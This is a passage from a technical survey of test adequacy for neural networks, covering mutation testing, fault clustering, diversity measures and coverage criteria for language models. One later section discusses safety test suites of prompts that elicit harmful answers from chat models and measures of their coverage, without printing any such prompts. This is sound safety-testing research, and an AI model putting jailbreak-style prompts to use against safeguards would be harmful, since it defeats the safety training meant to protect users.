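Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects deliberately introduced defects. Testers make many defective copies of a system, called mutants, and run the suite on each one. The suite kills a mutant if it tells the mutant apart from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored their Java suites this way.

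A surviving mutant usually points to a gap in the suite. The exception is an equivalent mutant, which behaves just like the original, so no test can kill it.

### Three places to damage a network

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted the method to neural networks. (Lei Ma also led the work on DeepGauge.) A network's behaviour depends on its training data, its training program and the weights that training produces. They defined rules for damaging each of these, called mutation operators:

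| What the tester damages | Examples of operators | Requires retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Duplicate, delete or mislabel some images, or add noise | Yes |
| Training program | Add or remove a layer, or remove an activation function | Yes |
| Trained weights | Add noise to weights, block a neuron or swap two neurons | No |

If one misclassified image were enough to kill a mutant, large suites would kill nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes. A suite kills class $c$ of mutant $m$ if it contains an image of that class that the original classifies correctly and the mutant does not. With $C$ the set of classes and $M$ the set of mutants, the score of suite $T$ is

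$$MS(T,M)=\frac{\sum_{m\in M}|\text{KilledClasses}(T,m)|}{|M|\times|C|}$$

*TEASMA* gives an example in which the choice of formula changes the score a lot. A suite has four images, showing the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. The original network reads all four correctly, one mutant misreads the first two, and another misreads all four. Each mutant misreads at least one image, so the ordinary mutation score is 100%. The class-based score is $(2+3)/(2\times10)=25\%$. A third formula averages the share of mutants that misread each image, which gives $(1+1+0.5+0.5)/4=75\%$.

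The class-based score rewards a suite for containing many classes. A suite containing only 3s can never score above 10%, however difficult the 3s are. This affects Ma and colleagues' main experiment, which compared suites drawn evenly from all classes with suites of the same size drawn mostly from one class. The formula gave an advantage to the even suites, which always scored higher.

The error rates are better evidence because they do not count classes. Mutants misclassified a larger share of the even suite in all 12 comparisons. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.23% against 0.17% on LeNet-5) and sometimes clear (17.2% against 13.4% on CIFAR-10).

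### Killing a mutant is a statistical decision

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the images in random order. Two networks trained with the same code and data therefore differ slightly in accuracy, so a small drop in accuracy from the original network to a mutant may be due to chance.

Operators that edit trained weights add randomness of their own, because they pick the neurons or weights at random. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, applied the same operator twice to one trained MNIST classifier. It inverts the activations of some neurons. The two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points, so a mutation score based on only one of them would depend heavily on luck. (These are the same five researchers who criticised NLC.)

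Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical definition of killing in 2020. The tester trains the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times, then measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the suite. The suite kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A common measure of size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by their typical spread:

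$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{original}}-\bar a_{\text{mutant}}}{s}$$

Suppose the originals average 99.0% on suite A and the mutants 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points in both groups. Then $d=1$, and a standard $t$-test on 20 runs each gives $p\approx0.003$, so suite A kills the mutant. On suite B, the averages are 99.00% and 98.98% with the same standard deviation, so $d=0.2$, $p\approx0.5$, and the mutant survives.

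This definition uses only overall accuracy. If a mutant misclassifies more 7s than the original but fewer 9s, its accuracy may stay the same, in which case the suite will not kill it even though the two networks behave differently.

### DeepCrime's operators

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella built statistical killing into a tool called DeepCrime, released in 2021. DeepCrime damages the training data or training program with 24 operators derived from real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, trace these faults to GitHub issues, interviews with experts and posts on the programming help site Stack Overflow. The operators include mislabelling data, lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), choosing the wrong loss function and stopping training too early.

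Many operators have an adjustable strength, such as the share of training data to delete. DeepCrime uses binary search to find the weakest setting that a suite can still detect. It first deletes 99% of the data. If the suite kills that mutant, the tool tries 49.5% next.

The mutation score compares the suite with the training data, which should be especially sensitive to damage. If even the training data cannot kill a mutant, DeepCrime treats the mutant as probably equivalent and leaves it out. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMetis*, give an example in which the training data detect the deletion of 10% or more of the data, but the test suite only detects deletions of 25% or more. The suite's score for this operator is

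$$\frac{0.99-0.25}{0.99-0.10}=\frac{0.74}{0.89}\approx0.83$$

A weaker suite that detected only deletions of 60% or more would score $0.39/0.89\approx0.44$. The overall score is the average across operators.

Jahangirova and Tonella compared mutation scores with neuron coverage and surprise coverage. According to Riccio and colleagues, mutation scores distinguished strong suites from weak ones better than the two coverage measures did. But for classifiers, Jahangirova and Tonella made the weak suites by removing images on which the network had low confidence. Those images lie close to the point where the network's answer changes, so even a slight mutation of the network tends to change its answer on them. Mutation scores should therefore do well in this comparison.

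The average uncertainty of the images would also distinguish these suites, without any mutants. A comparison in which the weak suite lacked certain classes or driving conditions would test coverage more fairly, because coverage is supposed to measure variety. The result does show that removing difficult images affects mutation scores more than coverage.

### Generating images that kill mutants

DeepMetis adds inputs to a test suite to raise its mutation score. It takes a mutant the suite failed to kill and searches for inputs that the original network handles correctly but the mutant does not. For digits, it alters images the same way DeepJanus does.

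The search has two objectives. One is to keep new inputs different from those it has already found. The other is to minimise

$$f_1(x)=\sum_{m} \text{eval}_m(x)$$

where $m$ runs over several trained copies of the mutant. If a copy reads the digit correctly, $\text{eval}_m(x)$ is its confidence in the right digit minus its confidence in the next most likely one. If the copy is wrong, the value is −1. Suppose five copies process an image, two misread it, and the other three are right by margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The total is $0.6-2=-1.4$. Using several copies stops the search from exploiting the quirks of one training run. On the gaze task below, five copies raised the average score to 68%, compared with 40% for one copy.

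Riccio and colleagues tested the tool on MNIST and on a network that estimates which way an eye is looking. The table shows the average score on the mutants they targeted:

| Suite | MNIST, score | MNIST, inputs added | Gaze, score | Gaze, inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak suite alone | 2% | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| With DeepMetis | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
| With DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | – | – |
| With DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |

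DLFuzz, which tries to raise neuron coverage, did almost as well as DeepMetis on MNIST. The difference was statistically significant for only 2 of the 12 mutants. But DeepMetis needed about a fifth as many images, which matters if people have to label them.

These gains depend on how weak the starting suites were. The full MNIST test set already killed every mutant, so Riccio and colleagues removed all images on which the network was less than fully confident, leaving 4,813 of the 10,000. The weakened suite could not detect even a mutant trained on only 10% of the data. Adding back 19 randomly chosen images from those removed would be a useful baseline, since the removed images are evidently good at killing mutants.

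Riccio and colleagues also tested whether the new inputs help against unknown faults. They set one mutant aside, generated inputs for mutants made with other operators, and checked whether the larger suite killed the one set aside. It did so 82% of the time, so the inputs were evidently not specific to the mutants that guided the search. But the unknown faults were themselves mutants, so the result matters in practice only if mutants resemble real faults.

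### The cost of retraining

Retraining makes DeepCrime very slow. In one test on LeNet-5 and MNIST, *TEASMA* reports that mutation analysis took over 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which edits trained weights. LeNet-5 is tiny, so training dozens of mutants 20 times each is infeasible for most large models.

Kim and colleagues tried to make weight edits more reliable. Many existing operators make drastic changes, such as reversing a neuron's sign, so any suite can kill the resulting mutants. Their method, MuFF, instead shrinks some weights from $w$ to $w(1-\lambda)$. It searches for a small $\lambda$ that still produces a detectable mutant, then makes more copies of the mutant until their average accuracy is stable. MuFF generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

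Kim and colleagues also report that MuFF is more sensitive than DeepCrime, meaning that its mutation score falls by a larger share when they weaken the test suite. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, gives a sensitivity of $0.6/0.8=0.75$. They found that MuFF's sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher on average, but Ahmed and colleagues describe it as slightly lower than DeepCrime's.

The measure is flawed in any case, because Kim and colleagues assign a perfect sensitivity of 1 when the weak suite yields no usable mutants. In some preliminary tests, this happened because none of the candidate mutants were stable, which is not a sign of quality.

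Other recent work tries to speed up mutation testing without new operators. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) groups similar neurons and mutants, and *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) also groups mutants. Grouping can change the score if mutants in the same group behave differently. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) aims to avoid any loss by storing and reusing results. For example, if a mutant differs from the original only in its last layer, there is no need to recompute the earlier layers.

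*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) focuses on choosing better mutants, and *TensorMutation* (2026) on learning how to edit the weights. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes replacing mutants with a measure of how widely test images spread in a latent space, on the premise that this spread correlates with the mutation score. If so, the measure would take much less computation, but it would share any weakness of the mutation score as a guide to real faults.

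### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Studies of ordinary software broadly support this assumption, but neural networks need separate evidence.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 real faults for which a corrected version existed. For each fault, they trained the faulty version, the corrected version and many mutants of the corrected version, five times each. They then calculated how often each test image exposed a mutant or a fault, meaning that the corrected network classified it properly and the other network did not. Call these shares $K_M(t)$ for the mutant and $K_F(t)$ for the fault. Two measures compare them:

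$$\text{coupling}=\frac{\sum_t\min(K_M(t),K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)},\qquad \text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_t\min(K_M(t),K_F(t))}{\sum_t\max(K_M(t),K_F(t))}$$

Consider a suite of three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes the mutant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposes the real fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The smaller values sum to 0.8 and the larger ones to 2.2. Coupling is $0.8/1.0=0.8$, because images that expose the mutant mostly expose the fault too. Similarity is only $0.8/2.2\approx0.36$, because the mutant does not reproduce the failure on image 3.

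DeepCrime's mutants were more realistic than DeepMutation++'s. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest typical similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour, and the differences were statistically significant. But even for DeepCrime's best operators, the median similarity was only about 0.25, so a typical mutant fails on quite different images from the model with the real fault.

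Coupling can also be high simply because a real fault makes the network misclassify almost everything. Nearly any image that exposes a mutant will then also expose the fault. Similarity is more informative in such cases because it counts the many images on which only the real fault causes a failure.

Even the faults presented as real are disputed. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five widely used collections of faults against four conditions: the faulty code, the correction and the training data each had to match the original source, and the data had to be realistic.

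| Collection | Faults examined | Met all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 1 |

Only 47 of 305 passed. In one case, a programmer asked on Stack Overflow why a model for predicting toxicity never gave negative values. The people who built the benchmark did not have the original data, so they split the list of correct answers quoted in the post into eight columns and used that as the training data. The result has little to do with the programmer's problem.

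Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, after dropping the data conditions for SFData, and succeeded with 49. They also found that DeepCrime's operators could fully simulate only 20% of the 305 faults. This figure understates DeepCrime's value, because almost half of the 305 come from SFData, which collects mismatches in the dimensions of a network's data. Such errors normally crash the program, so finding them doesn't require a carefully chosen test suite. Without SFData and TFBugs2018, the operators could fully simulate 43% of the faults.

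Their findings weaken Ahmed and colleagues' study, which took 67 of its 86 faults from DeepLocalize, DeepFD and Defects4ML. DeepCrime may also have had an advantage in that study, since DeepFD and Defects4ML drew partly on the same catalogue of faults as DeepCrime's operators. Damaging the training process still probably imitates developers' mistakes better than scrambling weights does, but how much better is uncertain.

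But mutants may not need to be realistic. Ma and colleagues say their operators are meant only to measure the quality of test data, not to imitate human mistakes. On this view, an unrealistic mutant is useful as long as suites that kill more mutants also find more faults in the original network. Checking whether they do requires a way to count those faults.

### From failures to faults

One fault, such as a batch of mislabelled 9s, can cause a thousand failures, so a suite with ten failures may reveal more faults than a suite with a thousand.

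In ordinary software, developers can often trace a failure to a particular line of code, but a network has no such line. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore estimate faults by grouping similar failures. *TEASMA* describes their method:

1. Run every misclassified image through VGG-16 and record the features it extracts.
2. Compress these features into fewer dimensions.
3. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points.
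4. Treat each cluster as one fault.

A suite's fault detection rate is the share of failure clusters from which it contains at least one image. Suppose a network's 100 known failures form clusters of 60, 30 and 10. Suite A contains 50 failures, all from the largest cluster, so its rate is about 33%. Suite B contains three failures, one from each cluster, so its rate is 100%.

The result depends on the clustering settings. Coarser settings might merge the three clusters into one, and both suites would then score 100%. Stricter settings might remove the smallest cluster, because HDBSCAN treats isolated points as noise. A rare fault with only a few failing images could go uncounted.

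Aghababaeyan and colleagues used two standard measures of cluster quality to choose among settings. One is the silhouette score, which is high when images are close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. They also inspected heatmaps of the features in each cluster and concluded that images in the same cluster failed because of the same fault.

Heatmaps are weak evidence of a common cause, though. VGG-16's features describe how VGG-16 represents an image, and the tested network may have failed for a different reason. Upright and slanted 9s could end up in different clusters even if the same labelling error caused both failures. Retraining the network on half of a cluster would be a stronger check. If it then handled the other half correctly but still failed on other clusters, the failures in that cluster would probably share a cause. Researchers could also plant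 a known labelling error and see whether the resulting failures form one cluster.

### Predicting fault detection

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues used these clusters to build *TEASMA*, a method for deciding whether a suite is good enough before anyone labels it. The tester first clusters the network's failures on its training data, then draws many subsets of that data, from small to large, and calculates each subset's mutation score and fault detection rate. The tester then fits a regression to predict the rate from the score. For a new suite, the tester calculates the mutation score and uses the regression to predict the fault detection rate, with a margin of error.

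The regression can also use other scores. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared four on seven networks and six image collections:

| Score | Typical error of the predicted rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mutation score, from edited weights | 9 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 18 |

The likelihood version of surprise coverage did not predict accurately. For the mutation score, predicted and actual rates agreed closely on every network, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement. This supports Ma and colleagues' argument that unrealistic mutants can be useful. The relation between score and faults was mostly curved and differed a lot between networks, so a tester can't interpret a mutation score of 80% without first fitting the curve for that network.

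Suite size probably explains part of this success. The method draws larger subsets to reach higher detection rates, and a larger subset will usually contain images from more clusters and also kill more mutants, even if neither causes the other. A regression on the number of images alone would show how much the mutation score adds. But size cannot explain why the mutation score did better than the other scores, since all of them were computed on the same subsets.

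The method also assumes that test images resemble the training data. If a camera moves to a snowy region, the network may have faults that caused no failures on the training data, and the predicted rate omits them. A high predicted rate is therefore a reason to trust a test result only under conditions similar to those in the training data.

### Choosing diverse images

If different-looking failures tend to have different causes, a varied suite should reveal more faults than a repetitive one of the same size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. Their most successful measure was geometric diversity. It represents each image by a vector $v_i$ of VGG-16 features, stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$, and calculates

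$$GD=\det(VV^{\top})$$

This is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, it depends only on the angle between them:

| Features of image 1 | Features of image 2 | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Identical images span no volume, and images with unrelated features span the most. The determinant works for comparing suites of the same size, but it is always zero when a suite has more images than there are features.

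On four image datasets and five networks, geometric diversity indicated the number of faults better than coverage criteria did, and it was faster to compute. Neuron and layer coverage did not correlate significantly with the number of faults.

The comparison favours geometric diversity, however, because both the diversity measure and the fault clusters use VGG-16 features. A suite that is spread out in this feature space will naturally fall into more clusters there. Coverage is based on the tested network's activations, so it lacks this advantage. Clustering the failures with features from a different network would show how much of the result depends on the shared features.

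Selecting for diversity alone also picks many images that the network classifies easily. DeepGD, a later tool from the same group, therefore searches for a set of unlabelled images that scores well on both geometric diversity and DeepGini's uncertainty measure. The diversity score makes it less likely to choose near-duplicates. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that DeepGD found more faults than other selection methods and that its images were more useful for retraining. The retraining result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the clusters being right.

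### Redundant failures and fragile repairs

Test generators are especially likely to produce near-duplicates, because a search that has found one way to fool a network can keep using it. In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su studied generators that transform existing images, for example by rotating or blurring them. They found that generators searching for ever more failures tend to get stuck producing similar failures with a few transformations.

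Suppose a generator can rotate, blur or darken images, and the network handles rotation worst. A search that rewards failures will mostly produce rotated images. It may report 10,000 failures and still show almost nothing about how well the network handles blur. DLFuzz's many near-repeats on VGG-19 fit this pattern.

Yuan, Wang and Su also found that fine-tuning a network on such failures corrected the errors that the generator had exposed but made the network less resilient to some other transformations. A developer who tested the fine-tuned network with the same generator would see an improvement and could easily miss the damage. Yan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they retrained networks on PGD images.

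They argue that earlier studies overlooked both problems because they usually used fewer than ten transformations. A tester who uses only rotation and blur cannot discover that fine-tuning has made a network worse at handling fog. Testers can reduce the risk by counting failures separately for each transformation and by checking a repaired network on transformations not used in the repair.

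## Adequacy testing of language models

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a network design whose neurons produce a separate output for every token. Testers who want to measure coverage have to decide which of these outputs to count. They also often can't say exactly which of the model's answers are wrong.

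### One neuron, many outputs

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part lets the representation of one token draw on other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. Suppose a neuron has outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 on the four tokens of a short sentence, and the threshold for neuron coverage is 0.75. Whether the sentence covers the neuron depends on how the tester combines the outputs:

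| Rule | Value | Covers the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tokens | 0.3 | No |
| Last token only | 0.1 | No |
| Highest value on any token | 0.9 | Yes |

Studies have used all three rules. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) average over the input tokens. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) use the last token of the prompt, because its representation can draw on everything before it. In *LeCov*, Xuan Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) count a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer. (Xuan Xie is not the Xiaofei Xie who led the work on DeepHunter.) Under this last rule, a long answer has more chances to cover a neuron than a short one, so a test suite can raise its score just by eliciting longer answers.

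Transformers are also much larger than the networks in earlier studies. LeNet-5 had 268 neurons. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has roughly 750,000 by Ren and colleagues' method, which counts the outputs of both parts of each layer, and larger models have millions. When Zhou and colleagues stored the internal states for 8,000 prompts, the files took up 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. They ruled out KMNC, NBC, SNAC and surprise coverage, which all require a pass over the training data. Ren and colleagues could include the first three because they fine-tuned each model on a single task and needed activation ranges only for that task.

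The oracle is also a problem. A positive or negative label for a film review is either right or wrong, but a sentence has many acceptable translations. BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference translation, so a good translation that uses other words can score low. Xie and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether answers were true, so that model's errors affect the count of failures.

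### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues ran the most careful test so far of whether the older criteria respond to failures in transformers. They used six models with between 12 million and 7 billion weights, covering the three main types of transformer:

- encoder models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), which turn a text into a representation that a classifier can use;
- decoder models (GPT-2 and Llama), which write text from left to right;
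- an encoder-decoder model (T5), which does both.

The models performed four classification tasks: sorting news stories by subject, judging the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also performed two generation tasks, translation and summarization. The criteria were neuron coverage at three thresholds, KMNC with three different section counts, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage, and two versions of NLC. One version of NLC skips inputs that would lower the score, so its score depends on the order of the inputs.

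For classification, they started with 5,000 test texts that the model handled correctly. They made two more sets of the same size by changing letters or words in these texts. The changes made the model switch to a wrong answer in the error set but left its answer the same in the noise set. In one example, a model comparing two questions kept its answer when "How" became "Htow" but changed it when "medicine" became "medicwne".

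Adding the error set to the original texts raised most scores, as in earlier studies. But this doubles the size of the suite, so the comparison that matters is with the noise set. The table gives the gain in percentage points from each set, averaged over the models of each type:

| Criterion | Decoder: noise | Decoder: errors | Encoder: noise | Encoder: errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: errors |
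|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Errors and noise had almost the same effect. Ren and colleagues report an average advantage for errors of 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their discussion of results. Neither figure exactly matches their printed table, where noise adds an average of 4.61 points and errors 4.84 across the 33 combinations of criterion and model type, a difference of 0.23 points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because on any of these figures harmless typos would have produced most of the gain from errors.

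Altered texts could raise some criteria little or not at all. On BERT, the original texts alone gave 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5.

NBC and SNAC have the opposite problem, because they count ordinary texts as extreme. The original texts crossed 45–50% of the boundaries that NBC counts, compared with 8.6% for LeNet-5 in Ma and colleagues' study. A simple calculation suggests why. If the ranges come from 5,000 reference texts and the suite contains 5,000 more of the same kind, each neuron's highest output is equally likely to occur in either group, so the suite should exceed about half of the limits. A suite of 10,000 should exceed $10{,}000/15{,}000$, or two thirds. Adding the error sets raised NBC to 62–70% on the classification tasks, which is about the increase expected from adding 5,000 more ordinary texts.

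The small difference between errors and noise is probably not all chance. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, including all three for neuron coverage at 0.75 and all three for causality-aware coverage. The decoder models look most promising, since errors added twice as much neuron coverage as noise did in them at the highest threshold. But a tester has only one suite and one score, and can't tell whether a gain of four points came from errors or from more harmless variation.

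Averaging over tokens may have made the criteria look worse. A misspelled word directly affects only a few tokens, and averaging dilutes their activations with those of the rest of the text. The last-token rule might separate errors from noise better. Ren and colleagues matched the kinds of change in the two sets but do not report how many changes each text contains. If the error set contained more edits, heavier alteration would account for part of even the 0.23 points.

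### Variety and guided search

The same criteria were much better at identifying varied test suites. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 original texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small subset, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the originals to score highest, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues used the same ranking for NLC, but Kim and colleagues dispute it.

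The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for generation, which makes 44 of 55, although the paper gives the total as 56. Most of the exceptions involve the larger set of copies, whose place in the order is debatable because more copies of the same texts aren't obviously more diverse. Between the two suites of 5,000, the originals scored higher in 52 of 55 cases and tied in the other three, where neuron coverage was nearly complete. Suite size can't explain this difference, so it is good evidence that coverage can detect repetition in text.

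Coverage also tended to rise with the number of classes. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was lowest for 2,500 texts from one class, higher for 5,000 from the same class, and highest for 5,000 from two classes. Nearly all the figures for the two-class suites are identical to those for the full original suites. This should happen only on tasks with two classes, so the result may be based on fewer tasks than the rest of the study.

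The last experiment used coverage to guide a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had made 10,000 new texts. The table shows how many of them made the classifiers fail:

| Guide | Failures among 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

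Using all three criteria raised the share of failures from 15.89% to 20.45%, which amounts to 29% more failures. The paper's summary reports this as a 4.56-point improvement, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which none of the tables supports. Neuron coverage alone made practically no difference.

Even the larger gain may not be due to coverage. As with DeepHunter, only the guided program returned altered texts to the queue, where changes could accumulate. With three criteria, a rise in any one of them was enough for a text to be returned, so presumably more texts were.

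Xie and colleagues did include a version that returns texts to the queue at random. On one set of factual questions, Llama 2 answered untruthfully on 60% of the tests from the random version and 86% of those from the version guided by their best neuron criterion. This result is more favourable to coverage, but their program also deleted, inserted and swapped words. Ren and colleagues avoided swaps because "I saw a man with a telescope" can become "I saw a telescope with a man". If such a change alters what a question asks, the model may answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong.

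### Prompts that elicit harmful answers

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, and safety testers look for prompts on which this training fails. An adequacy criterion that scored these prompts differently from ordinary ones might help testers judge a test suite.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 prompts written to elicit harmful answers. These are the average increases in coverage, measured on the attention part of each layer:

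| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 prompts that elicit harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz's distance criterion | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

The number of top-1 patterns again only reflects the number of inputs, since 500 is a third of 1,500. The other four criteria do separate the two groups. Suite size does not explain this difference, because replacing ordinary questions with the 500 harmful prompts also raised neuron coverage by 10.7% on average, while replacing them with paraphrases lowered it by 4.0%.

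However, paraphrases are a weak control. They repeat the subjects of the original questions in ordinary language, while the other prompts differ in both subject and wording. Plain harmful requests, which the safety-trained models tend to refuse, raised neuron coverage by 6.2%, so part of the increase comes from the subject alone. The largest increase, 24.1%, occurred in Pythia, which has no safety training that could fail. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual wording may explain the difference in such models, and it could equally explain much of the difference in the others. Harmless questions in equally unusual wording would control for this, as noise did for Ren and colleagues. Xie and colleagues did not test whether their criteria separate these prompts from ordinary ones.

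A newer approach measures only the activity that seems relevant to safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, take 100 harmful requests and record the model's internal state $h(x)$ for each in several middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most. The score of a new prompt on direction $j$ is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

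where $v_j$ is the direction and $\mu_0$ the average state of the 100 requests. With only two neurons, an average of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), a prompt with the state (6, 5) scores $0.6\times4+0.8\times4=5.6$. This passes the threshold of 5 that Wei and colleagues use, so the prompt covers the direction. Their simplest criterion is the share of directions that a suite covers, and five others adapt top-*k* coverage, KMNC and similar ideas.

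They started with a suite of harmful requests from SorryBench, a public safety benchmark, and added different kinds of prompt. The figures below average their results over three models and over all the criteria in each group:

| Prompts added | Five neuron criteria | Six RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Further harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Rephrased requests | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
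| Prompts that elicited harmful answers | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Harmless prompts add little to RACC scores but raise scores on the neuron criteria the most. On a second benchmark, scores on the neuron criteria rose by 43.3%. Everyday prompts probably do exercise parts of the model that harmful requests don't, so this increase isn't really a malfunction. But the neuron criteria are unsuitable for judging a safety test suite, because adding recipes and travel questions would raise its score.

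RACC is much less successful at distinguishing prompts that cause failures from further harmful requests. Prompts that cause failures raised the score by 7.7%, compared with 5.8% for the further requests, and on Vicuna, one of the three models, both raised it by 7.6%. The directions also come from requests in the same benchmark as the suites, so a kind of harm that the 100 requests leave out may have no direction of its own, and a suite could reach full coverage without testing it.

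### Coverage of learned features

Sparse autoencoders cover a much broader range of concepts than directions chosen for safety, which cover only one subject. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, and another language model can label them by reading the texts that activate them. This partly answers the old objection that a single neuron rarely represents anything in particular.

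Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such features to find out what benchmarks leave untested. The coverage of concept $c$ in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi(b,c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in b}s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i\in b}s_{c',i}}$$

where $s_{c,i}$ is the concept's average activation per token on test item $i$, and $K$ is the number of concepts. If three concepts have total activations of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their coverage is 2, 1 and 0.

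They applied this to Llama 3.1 and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. About 1% of the concepts (314) were missing from all ten, including regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. English football was among the most heavily covered. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, though a mathematics test does not need to include most of them.

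A developer can act on this result more easily than on a list of inactive neurons, because a missing concept indicates what kind of question to write. But the score is relative, so it can fall when tests are added. If new items raise the first concept's total from 6 to 15 in the example above, the average becomes 6 and the second concept's coverage drops from 1 to 0.5. The measure is therefore useful for finding gaps but wouldn't work as a stopping rule.

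In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure called feature activation coverage. They identify the task-relevant features that a large reference collection activates, then calculate the percentage of those features that a smaller dataset also activates. A dataset that activates 150 of the reference's 200 features scores 75%. Across datasets, the score correlated at 0.95 with the performance of models trained on them. Li's group built the measure for choosing training data, though, and examples that teach a model something new aren't necessarily ones on which a finished model fails. Neither group compared the failures found by high- and low-coverage test suites of the same size.

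The percentage also depends on which features the autoencoder has learned and where it is attached. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that several thousand prompts activated more than 99% of the features in some first layers, but a smaller share in deeper ones. Some of the remaining features may activate only rarely and others never, so the highest percentage that tests could reach is unknown.

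Rare concepts are a more serious problem. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), autoencoders recover concepts that are rare in their training data less reliably than common ones. Bohacek and colleagues say their method can't detect concepts that the tested model doesn't represent. If a dangerous but unusual subject has no feature, omitting it from the test suite doesn't lower the score, which is then higher than it should be.

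### Covering behaviours

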